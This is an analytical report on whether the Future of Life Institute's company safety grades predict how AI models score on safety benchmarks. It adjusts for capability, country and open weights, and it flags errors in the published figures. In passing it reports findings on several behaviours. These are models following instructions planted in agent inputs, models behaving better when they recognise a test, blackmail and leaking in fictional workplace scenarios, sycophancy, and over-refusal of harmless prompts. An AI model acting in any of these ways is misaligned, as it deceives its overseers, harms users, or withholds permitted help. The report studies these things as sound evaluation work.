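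Removing a single company can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Without Alibaba, the correlation for HELM Safety rises from 0.66 to 0.90. Without Z.ai, the correlation for AIR-Bench rises from 0.59 to 0.71, and without Google DeepMind, the one for CAIS rises from 0.79 to 0.89. There is no good reason to exclude any of these companies, but with only eight data points, someone who wanted a particular result could change the correlation this much by dropping one.

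### Errors and gaps in the figures

Gemini has a score of 0.00 on BBQ. FLI's printed average of 0.87 is the average of only the other four tests. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70 and Gemini would drop from joint fourth to seventh.

Leaving it out was probably right. BBQ questions have three answer choices, so guessing would get about a third of them right. A capable model that gets none right is more likely to be answering in a form that the scoring program can't read. Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* notes that HELM runs the test as forced multiple choice with no worked examples, so a model has to infer the expected format. Mistral's score of 0.14 is also well below what guessing would get, but FLI included it in Mistral's average.

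Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar failures when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On one reasoning test, a version of Llama 2 produced no scorable answer to any item. The researchers dropped four benchmarks because the ranking of models seemed to reflect formatting more than ability. However, all four called for free-text answers, and the multiple-choice benchmarks they checked mostly didn't have this problem, so the parallel with BBQ is only suggestive.

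Counting Gemini's zero on BBQ lowers the HELM Safety correlation from 0.66 to 0.50. Dropping BBQ for all eight companies, which is the fairest fix, lowers it to 0.36.

Gemini's AIR-Bench result has a different problem. Its four sub-scores are 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85, but the printed average is 0.77. Even a weighted average can't be lower than every score in it, so at least one of the five numbers must be wrong. If the sub-scores are right, Gemini's average is about 0.83 and the correlation rises from 0.59 to 0.72.

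Alibaba has no CAIS result for Agent Red Teaming, which tests attacks on AI agents, so its average covers five tests while the other companies' averages cover six. The missing result has little effect on the correlation, which would be between 0.76 and 0.83 if Alibaba scored anywhere between the best and worst of the other seven companies. Dropping the test for every company lowers the correlation to 0.60, because Agent Red Teaming is the test that agrees most closely with the grades.

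Rounding slightly affects the correlation. Five of the eight companies have a TrustLLM total of 0.57 or 0.58. Recalculating the totals from the six sub-scores separates them and raises the correlation from 0.74 to 0.76, which makes it statistically significant at the 5% level. Whether the correlation counts as a finding should not depend on that threshold.

### Results for single tests

Averages hide large differences between tests. FLI publishes separate results for the tests in HELM Safety and CAIS, so each of the eleven tests can be correlated with the overall grade. The signs are set so that a positive correlation always means better-graded companies have safer scores.

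| Test | Suite | What it measures | Correlation with FLI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | CAIS | agents' resistance to misuse and planted instructions | 0.96 (seven companies) |
| BBQ | HELM | social bias in multiple-choice answers | 0.89 (seven companies) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | CAIS | overconfidence on hard academic questions | 0.74 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CAIS | help with hazardous virology | 0.71 |
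| HarmBench | HELM | refusal of harmful requests | 0.66 |
| MASK | CAIS | honesty under pressure | 0.60 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | HELM | refusal of blunt, obviously harmful requests | 0.45 |
| Machiavelli | CAIS | deception in text-based games | 0.31 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | HELM | responses to old adversarial prompts | 0.22 |
| TextQuests | CAIS | needless harm in text adventures | -0.14 |
| XSTest | HELM | refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | -0.15 |

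The Agent Red Teaming results support the ratings most strongly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored 41.5 and 44.5, Google DeepMind's 68.0 and Z.ai's 75.8, while those of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored between 90 and 91. The order among the last three isn't meaningful, but the rank correlation with company grades is still 0.93 when they are treated as tied. This is the only one of the tests in which models face attackers who keep trying. Jailbreak bounties and outside testing may plausibly help companies do better on it, but richer companies with stronger models may also do better for other reasons.

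BBQ's agreement with the company grades is less reassuring. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They give the example of a question that asks which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the text doesn't say. Both a prejudiced model and one that reasons poorly would get it wrong. Without BBQ, the correlation between FLI's grades and HELM Safety is only 0.36, so if BBQ mostly measures reasoning, much of the agreement between them has little to do with safety.

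XSTest, at the other end of the table, is the only HELM test that penalises a model for refusing too much. The grades don't predict its scores at all. Mistral scored 0.94, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. TextQuests has a similar result for a different reason. xAI's model was by far the least harmful player, scoring 3.9 while the other seven scored between 17.2 and 26.2. That score and a 43.9 in virology, nearly the same as Anthropic's, are why xAI comes third on CAIS despite its F for Current Harms.

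### Whether the benchmarks agree with each other

A rating can't be expected to predict a set of tests much better than the tests predict one another. Across the same eight companies, correlations between pairs of the four suites range from 0.47 (HELM Safety with AIR-Bench) to 0.77 (AIR-Bench with TrustLLM), with an average of 0.67. FLI's overall score has an average correlation of 0.69 with the four suites, so it predicts a suite about as well as another suite does. This is a better result for FLI than the correlations alone suggest, although the score has an advantage because it includes the suites. Mistral also raises both averages. Without it, they are 0.54 for FLI's score and 0.49 for the pairs of suites.

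Larger comparisons find weaker agreement. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks meant to measure the same thing usually rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks often don't. For refusal and bias, many of the correlations were near zero or negative. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. They note that this needn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

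*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* shows that changing the scorer alone can greatly change a benchmark's results. One benchmark's scorer counted 97% of replies to its own prompts as unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer counted about 12% of the same replies as unsafe. The middle of the ranking was unstable, and one model there moved nine places out of 13. Benchmarks agreed reasonably well on concrete harms such as fraud, and poorly on privacy, political campaigning and hate. The ranks of FLI's eight companies are also steadier at the ends than in the middle, with Mistral always last, OpenAI always in the top half, and Z.ai anywhere from first to sixth.

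Tests of AI agents disagree even more. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks across 18 models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and 0 when they have no common order, was 0.10. However, one of the four benchmarks added almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the eleven models in the calculation had a perfect score on it.

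Six of FLI's companies have a model with results on the other three tests. When each company is represented by its leading model, FLI's July scores have a correlation of 0.83 with results on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to hit a target. The correlation is 0.41 with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and -0.94 with AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. According to Li and colleagues, the AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time against the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 40% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.20.

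That last result is hard to reconcile with Agent Red Teaming, which also covers planted instructions but gives nearly the reverse order. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by suggesting that very capable agents follow every instruction they meet, including planted ones. They add that the pattern was consistent across AgentDojo's different settings. But they calculated attack success as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If a higher score actually means that more attacks succeeded, their results would be reversed but just as consistent across settings. The correlation with FLI's grades would then be +0.94, close to the 0.96 for Agent Red Teaming. Readers can't tell from the published table which way the score runs, so the -0.94 is weak evidence until someone checks the scoring. A correction would also raise the agreement among the four benchmarks.

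### What a good score can leave out

Most of these tests reward models for refusing harmful requests but don't penalize them for refusing harmless ones. Only one of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed explicitly measures over-refusal, and XSTest is the main check for it in FLI's collection. Desai and colleagues found a strong correlation between better refusal scores and worse over-refusal scores, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation among 21 open-weight models. The results may differ because the studies tested different models.

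A model can earn a good safety score by being unhelpful. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that, among models that AI agents had trained, the one with the lowest measured risk on a safety test called FORTRESS also refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for a standard NVIDIA model. In a more extreme case from Wang and colleagues, a rule that always returns the same verdict outscored five real models on a benchmark for recognising unsafe behaviour.

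HELM Safety is also an easier test than its description in the index suggests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM puts each harmful request to the model directly, while the original benchmark wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. FLI nevertheless lists HarmBench as a measure of jailbreak resistance. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one kind of attack in 2024, scores fell by about 26% on average and the ranking changed. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third of nine models to sixth, and the smaller GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. A correlation with the direct version is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist someone determined to misuse it.

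Several of the tests are also close to saturation, the point where a test becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that high scores among the best models pointed to this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found most models from 2024 and 2025 between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and AIMS now marks all five of its tests as saturated. Differences at the top, such as Alibaba's 0.98 against Anthropic's 0.96, probably mean nothing. Scores in the lower half of FLI's table still vary widely on HarmBench, BBQ and XSTest, so the suite can separate weak models from strong ones even if it can't rank the strong ones.

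The remaining differences in benchmark results may not reflect differences in harm to people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, which gives a minor lapse the same weight as a disastrous one. It also warns against treating refusal rates as measures of real-world outcomes, since halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

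Some developers seem to share these doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, most of them in industry. Those in industry said they don't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations and rely on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. Five interviews can't represent the industry, but if this is common, a company could have excellent internal testing that doesn't target what HELM Safety measures. A weak correlation would then understate what its practices achieve.

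A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Li, Fung and colleagues list this as a risk of AI agents. Of the 40 agent benchmarks they reviewed, 16 judge individual actions and only three evaluate a model's underlying tendencies. The prompts in FLI's suites should be easy to recognise, because most have been public for years. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* notes that HELM reuses the old transcripts as a fixed set of items. Developers may also have trained on such prompts, deliberately or by accident, which would raise scores even if the model did not recognise the test.

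These two problems could make the ratings look either more or less predictive than they are. If the most capable models recognise tests most often, then the scores of highly graded companies are probably the most inflated, and the true agreement is lower than 0.6 to 0.8. If less careful companies train more on public test prompts, their scores are inflated instead, and the true agreement is higher. FLI's grading sheet for the four suites lists no check for either problem, so the size of the effect is unknown.

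### Adding SaferAI's ratings and more companies

SaferAI's scores avoid the overlap with benchmark results, but only four of the twelve companies it rated (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) appear in FLI's benchmark table. For those four, SaferAI's scores have a correlation of 0.74 with both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, 0.95 with TrustLLM and 0.80 with CAIS. With four companies, correlations like these often arise by chance.

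Older results extend the comparison to two more companies. Stanford HAI's chart of HELM Safety scores includes Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at about 0.91, and Cohere's Command R Plus, at about 0.86, but no model from Amazon or Microsoft. The chart also covers 2025 models from the other four companies, which are a better match for SaferAI's scores because those scores are based on the companies' 2025 frameworks.

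| Developer | SaferAI | Model | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 33% | GPT-5 | 0.98 |
| Meta | 21% | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 |
| xAI | 16% | Grok 4 | 0.84 |
| Cohere | 8% | Command R Plus | 0.86 |

The correlation is 0.87, just under the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six companies. It falls to 0.83 if Gemini 3 Pro is used for Google DeepMind instead. This is the strongest sign so far that the agreement isn't only a product of FLI's method, but it rests on just six companies, one of them represented by a model from 2024. The comparison also leaves out every company without a framework, including Alibaba, which accounts for most of the disagreement between HELM Safety and company grades in other comparisons.

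Llama 4 Maverick can also represent Meta in FLI's July table, but it is a poor substitute because Meta has since replaced it with Muse Spark. Including Meta barely changes the correlation between grades and HELM Safety scores, from 0.66 to 0.65. For AIR-Bench, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives Maverick a score of 0.71. That would rank Meta eighth of nine, compared with fourth by grade, and lower the correlation from 0.59 to 0.45.

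## Whether capability, country or developer explains the pattern

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades of the eight companies and the most capable models, and Mistral is probably last on both. If more capable models do better on safety benchmarks regardless of their developers' practices, capability alone could produce the moderate agreement between grades and benchmark scores.

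### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in the models of 2024. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put them on one scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that differed most between models. They used this sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, with signs set so that a higher safety result always meant safer.

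| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | social bias | -0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | refusing harmful requests under attack | -0.28 to -0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful choices in text-based games | -0.50 |
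| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | -0.81 to -0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level adds little to what a capability test already measures. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". But on the jailbreak tests, which are closest to what people usually mean by a safe model, more capable models were slightly easier to break.

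These correlations describe what developers had done by 2024, and they can change even if the tests stay the same. If the companies with the strongest models start training harder against jailbreaks, capability and jailbreak resistance will rise together. There are some signs of this. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance in 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 after newer models brought the total to 41, though the increase could be due to chance. Among the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), even the MACHIAVELLI deception score now has a mildly positive correlation with capability, about 0.4.

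How closely a safety test's scores track capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the subject. Wang and colleagues also ran R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. Balanced accuracy, which credits right answers on both safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16.

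### Adjusting the grades for capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, which covers most of the models behind the safety scores. For Alibaba and Z.ai, the capability scores below are for the version after the one tested. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that ranks models on combined benchmark results, put the tested versions in the same order in April 2026. The scores for the top three companies come second-hand from Tech Jacks Solutions.

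| Developer | Model with an index score | Capability index | Capability rank | FLI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158 | 1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 156 | 3 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 6 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 7 | 6 |
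| Mistral | none | – | 8 | 8 |

Mistral's place is a guess, weakly supported by Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests AI agents on tax work. Mistral Large 3 scored 0% on that test, compared with 6.9% for DeepSeek's model and 10.3% for Google's. Leaving Mistral out lowers the adjusted correlations reported below by at most 0.05.

Grades and capability have a rank correlation of 0.88, which is higher than the correlation between the grades and any of the four benchmark suites. Only Anthropic differs by more than one place between the two lists. On the CAIS tests, the scores have a correlation of 0.786 with the grades and 0.524 with capability, so the partial correlation between grades and scores, adjusted for capability, is

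(0.786 − 0.881 × 0.524) / √((1 − 0.881²)(1 − 0.524²)) = 0.80

The same calculation for all four suites gives these results.

| Suite | Grade and suite | Capability and suite | Grade and suite, adjusted for capability | Adjusted, if Anthropic ranks first on capability | Adjusted, grade without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | -0.12 | 0.40 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.20 | -0.21 |
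| TrustLLM | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| CAIS | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Adjusting for capability lowers the average correlation between safety grades and benchmark scores from 0.69 to 0.45. On HELM Safety, almost no correlation remains, and capability alone predicts the scores slightly better than the grades do. On CAIS, the correlation does not weaken, and it is the only one of the four to pass the threshold for significance, which is about 0.75 with eight companies and one adjustment.

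The uncertainty is very large. The HELM Safety result is compatible with a true value anywhere from -0.70 to 0.80, and the CAIS result with anything from 0.13 to 0.97. Whether the grades seem to add much also depends heavily on where Anthropic ranks on capability, and the capability index can't reliably separate Claude Opus 4.7 from the top model, GPT-5.5 Pro. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the two-point gap between them lies within GPT-5.5 Pro's margin of error (155 to 161). If Anthropic's model were really the most capable of the eight, the average adjusted correlation would drop to 0.19, and even CAIS would fall below the threshold.

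The link between safety grades and CAIS results remains after accounting for capability because of three companies. Anthropic and xAI do better on the CAIS tests than their capability would suggest, and Google DeepMind does worse. Each company's rank by grade is one or two places closer to its CAIS rank than its rank by capability is. A useful rating should add this kind of information, but the difference amounts to four places in total.

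The safety grades predicted results on Agent Red Teaming better than on any other CAIS test. But with the three worst scores treated as tied, the results correlate as strongly with capability as with the grades (0.93 for both), so the test supports the grades less than it first seemed to.

Adjusting for capability might also remove some of the effect of good practice. Post-training shapes both how well a model performs tasks and what it refuses, so a company that does it carefully may gain on both. The unadjusted average of 0.69 probably overstates how well the ratings predict safe behavior, and the adjusted 0.45 may understate it, but eight companies are too few to show by how much.

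### Differences between developers

Comparing models from the same developer better separates capability from everything else a company does. Wang and colleagues did this with 41 models from 12 organisations. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, run the same way for every model. They measured behaviour with misalignment and jailbreak safety tests. For the misalignment test, they put models into fictional workplace scenarios and counted how often the models avoided blackmail or leaking information over 100 decisions. For the jailbreak test, they used 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates.

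If capability made models safer, a developer's more capable models should usually be its safer ones. Six developers had enough models to check.

| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | -0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | -0.60 | -0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | -0.40 | -0.40 |
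| Mistral | 4 | -1.00 | -0.40 |
| Weighted average | | -0.14 | 0.26 |

The averages are close to zero, but the figures for individual developers vary widely in both directions. These figures are very noisy because each developer has only four or five models. Mistral's -1.00 could be chance, since four models in random order would line up perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in twelve.

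Wang and colleagues then adjusted the safety ranks for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between the seven developers with at least three models. They used ε², which is roughly the share of variation between groups after a correction for group size. It was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks. When they removed one developer at a time, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks, so no single company produces the result. Models with similar capability scores could behave very differently. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, while xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

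This is good evidence that who made a model matters beyond how capable it is, but it doesn't show that ratings pick up the difference, because the calculation uses only the developers' names. The effect sizes would be the same if Anthropic had an F and Mistral a C+. The few jailbreak scores that Wang and colleagues mention in their text fit the grades, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at 0.98 to 0.99, DeepSeek-V3 at 0.37 and Mistral-Large at 0.09. But these are extremes chosen as illustrations, and four developers are too few to prove much.

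Wang and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Their capability score covers knowledge but not skills such as planning and using tools, so differences in unmeasured capability could explain some of the developer effect. Each developer contributes few models, and some developers' models are all similarly capable. They limit their findings to the models they tested, report no significance test for the developer effect and make no causal claim. The misalignment scenarios are fictional, and results from the two halves of the scenario set agree only moderately.

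They also found that, after adjusting for capability, models' scores on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with their jailbreak scores. This is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. But it suggests that a model's results on an existing test could help predict its results on a new test of this kind, which provides a baseline for judging the ratings' predictive value.

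#### A result that looks like a contradiction

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* found no significant difference between any two models, although its overall test of whether the 20 models differed was significant (p = .04). Its author attributes the lack of significant pairs to having only ten scores per model, but the method of analysis is probably a bigger reason. Every model was tested on the same ten topics, and the average score ranged from 24.3% on privacy and impersonation to 95.7% on misinformation. The published test treats these differences between topics as random noise. Removing them using the paper's own statistics raises the F value for differences between models from 1.68 to about 6.4, which would almost never happen by chance. The 34-point gap between the best and worst models then becomes clearly significant.

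Models from the same developer also scored close together. The two Claude models scored 86.2% and 86.0%, OpenAI's three scored between 83.1% and 85.5%, and Mistral's two scored 70.3% and 69.7%. Capability does not easily explain this pattern, because size made little difference within these families. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three, scored only 0.2 points below the full GPT-4.1, and Mistral Small scored slightly higher than Mistral Large 2.

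SaferAI scored the frameworks of seven of these developers in the same year, so the results allow another check on the ratings. Each developer's average result has a rank correlation of 0.75 with its SaferAI score, just short of the 0.79 needed for significance with seven companies. Amazon's models did better than its framework score predicted, and Meta's did worse. The check includes two companies that the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade, Amazon and Cohere. But it isn't adjusted for capability, and Cohere's last place on both lists raises the correlation considerably.

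#### Sycophancy and cooperation

Developer differences also appear in behaviour that refusal tests don't cover. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) gave 18 models from six developers short passages with blanks to fill. One blank measured a tendency such as deferring to the user, and three others were decoys. Five developers ranked in a fairly consistent order across 14 scales where one end counts as a fault (Kendall's W = 0.53). Anthropic's models had the fewest faults on average, followed by those of OpenAI, Mistral, Google and Meta.

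The 14 scales overlap more than the paper suggests. Five measure some form of deference, and one appears twice with its ends reversed. Merging the five and dropping the repeat leaves nine scales and barely changes W, which becomes 0.50. So the consistency seems real, at least for these models.

The developers' ranking here correlates at 0.7 with their July 2026 grades, but a correlation that high often arises by chance with five companies. Most of the mismatch comes from Mistral, which ranks third here and last in the index. Meta's last place in this ranking is also doubtful, because it depends largely on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B did better than all three Anthropic models on false balance (treating a weak position as the equal of a strong one). Bosnjakovic reports that models from one developer differ from each other about as much as the developers do, so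 even a perfect company rating would leave out a lot about any given model.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted cooperation better than model size, reasoning ability or generation. Competitive play hardly differed between developers.

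But a developer's cooperation rate could change a lot between generations. Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. The larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%, so part of OpenAI's fall reflects model size. Cooperation in a game isn't safety in the usual sense, and an agent that always cooperates may be easy to exploit. Still, these swings show that a strong developer effect may not last, which matters to anyone using a company's safety grade to predict how its models will behave.

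### Chinese rules on content

Alibaba's and Z.ai's models do better on some benchmarks than one would expect from the companies' D- grades, and Chinese regulation is a possible reason. According to the Future of Life Institute, national measures on generative AI require providers to file their services with the authorities and assess their security, and a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance, so in practice companies have to follow it.

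The AIR-Bench results fit this explanation best. AIR-Bench counts only refusals, and all three Chinese companies rank higher on it than they do by grade. Z.ai ranks three places higher, DeepSeek two, and Alibaba one or two. On CAIS, which tests a wider range of behaviour, all three rank the same as they do by grade.

Rules on content should have the most effect on content safety, which AIR-Bench scores separately and which covers material such as child sexual abuse. The three Chinese models average 0.85 in this category, against 0.81 for the four American ones. In the other three categories, the two averages are within about 0.01 of each other. The difference in content safety is in the expected direction, but it's tiny, and one company could account for it. Grok 4.3 scored only 0.70, and without it the American average would also be 0.85.

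The rules would also leave models less safe in areas they don't cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. On hazardous virology questions, where lower is safer, the three Chinese models scored between 98.4 and 100, close to the worst possible result. But Google's model scored 99.5 and Mistral's 100, so this weakness isn't specific to Chinese models.

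DeepSeek is the main difficulty for this explanation. It works under the same national rules as the other two, and the Future of Life Institute places both DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province, so they share local rules too. Yet Alibaba's model averaged 0.98 on HELM Safety and DeepSeek's averaged 0.80. Most of the gap comes from two of the five tests. Alibaba scored 0.99 and DeepSeek 0.68 on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, and they scored 0.94 and 0.49 on BBQ, which tests for bias. DeepSeek did almost as well as Alibaba on the other three.

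One possible reason is that the rules apply to services, so a provider can comply by adding filters to its own app, and a direct test of the model would miss those filters. DeepSeek may rely on filters more than Alibaba does, but nobody has published a comparison. Capability could also be a reason, since DeepSeek's model has the lowest index score of the three.

Regulation may well raise refusal rates in China, but it can't explain the wider agreement between grades and behaviour. The four American companies in the benchmark data aren't subject to such rules, and their grades correlate positively with scores on all four suites, from 0.74 to 0.95. Among the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek has the lowest grade and the worst score on every suite. These groups are far too small for statistical significance, but grades and behaviour still match within each country, which they shouldn't if country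 were the whole explanation.

### Open weights and company resources

Alibaba and DeepSeek also differ in how they release their models. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of V4 Pro for anyone to download, while Alibaba offers its Max models only as a service. Z.ai and Mistral also publish their models' parameters. On HELM Safety, the three open models have the lowest averages, 0.67 to 0.81, and the five closed models all score 0.87 or more. If the eight scores were assigned at random, the three open models would have the lowest averages one time in 56.

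That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the pattern only became apparent after the results were in. It would also disappear if Gemini's zero on BBQ were counted, or if Z.ai's strangely low XSTest score turned out to be a technical fault. The pattern is absent from AIR-Bench, where Z.ai's open model comes first.

Releasing a model's weights could lower both a company's grade and its benchmark scores, which would make the two agree even if the company's other practices had no effect. Open release affects the grade directly because the Future of Life Institute, in its indicator on retraining, treats full release of the weights as a way for users to remove a model's safeguards. It could also affect benchmark scores, because a company that runs its own model can filter requests without a tester noticing but can't do that for a copy on someone else's computer.

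The effect of company resources is harder to test, because developers keep most of their safety spending private. Total wealth doesn't determine the results. Google and Meta have made large profits for far longer than Anthropic or OpenAI but have lower grades, and Google's model does worse on every suite than the company's grade would predict. Alibaba is also very large, but its grade is a D-. Like Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, it has no public programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in its models.

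Spending more on training doesn't seem to make models safer automatically either. Ren and colleagues also compared scores on each benchmark with the computing used to train the models, a rough guide to their cost. The correlation was 0.83 for TruthfulQA but between -0.09 and -0.23 for the three jailbreak tests. Those figures are from 2024, when companies put less work into jailbreak resistance than some do now.

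Money may still matter at the bottom of the table. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are the smallest of the eight companies, they publish their models' parameters, and their models are among the less capable. Any of these traits could explain their low HELM Safety scores, and comparing the eight companies can't separate the traits' effects. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick helps a little to separate money from openness, because Meta is a rich company that published the model's parameters. The model's HELM Safety score of about 0.91 is higher than the current scores of Google's and xAI's closed models, so publishing parameters doesn't by itself prevent a good result. But it scored lower than DeepSeek on AIR-Bench, 0.71 to 0.78, so a large budget doesn't ensure a good result either.

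## Whether models change when their developer's rating changes

A comparison of eight companies on one date can't separate the effects of their safety practices from those of their country, wealth or ownership. Following one company over time keeps some of these factors roughly constant. For example, Alibaba was a large Chinese company in both December 2025 and July 2026, so its size and nationality can't easily explain a change in its results between those dates. If safety practices matter, a company that improves them should later release better-behaved models.

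Both the models and the index change between editions. Companies release new and usually more capable models, so capability remains a confounder. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used 42 indicators in December 2024, then 33, 35 and 37 in the next three editions. It dropped carbon offsets, replaced two one-off security tests with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set, and added incidents and military use. Only four reviewers served on all four panels. Grades also changed meaning. In 2024, a C in Risk Assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, but by July 2025 it meant moderate confidence with concerning gaps.

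### Four editions side by side

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), included AIR-Bench results but no HELM Safety results. Each cell below gives an edition's overall grade and score, HELM Safety average, and AIR-Bench average, in that order and as printed. Z.ai appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
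|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C 2.13 / – / 0.93 | C+ 2.64 / 0.97 / 0.82 | C+ 2.67 / 0.97 / 0.90 | C+ 2.66 / 0.96 / 0.86 |
| OpenAI | D+ 1.32 / – / 0.63 | C 2.10 / 0.98 / 0.85 | C+ 2.31 / 0.98 / 0.93 | C 2.28 / 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ 1.55 / – / 0.82 | C- 1.76 / 0.91 / 0.74 | C 2.08 / 0.91 / 0.74 | C 2.01 / 0.87 / 0.77 |
| Meta | F 0.65 / – / 0.59 | D 1.06 / 0.91 / 0.69 | D 1.10 / 0.91 / 0.71 | D+ 1.32 / – / – |
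| xAI | D- 0.75 / – / – | D 1.23 / 0.86 / 0.51 | D 1.17 / 0.84 / 0.40 | F 0.65 / 0.87 / 0.77 |
| Z.ai | D 1.11 / – / – | F 0.62 / – / – | D 1.12 / – / 0.55 | D- 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | not rated | F 0.37 / 0.87 / 0.53 | D 1.02 / 0.87 / 0.48 | F 0.47 / 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | D- 0.98 / – / 0.79 | D- 0.87 / 0.98 / 0.86 |

The HELM Safety scores from July and December 2025 can be compared directly. Comparisons with July 2026 are more reliable without BBQ, the bias test on which several models got implausibly low scores that year. For example, DeepSeek's published average fell from 0.87 to 0.80, but without BBQ it rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

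The AIR-Bench averages in the two December editions are simple means of four category scores, but several in the July editions are not. Using simple means for every edition gives xAI scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.79, and removes most of DeepSeek's apparent fall in 2025. The changes in AIR-Bench scores discussed below are calculated from simple means.

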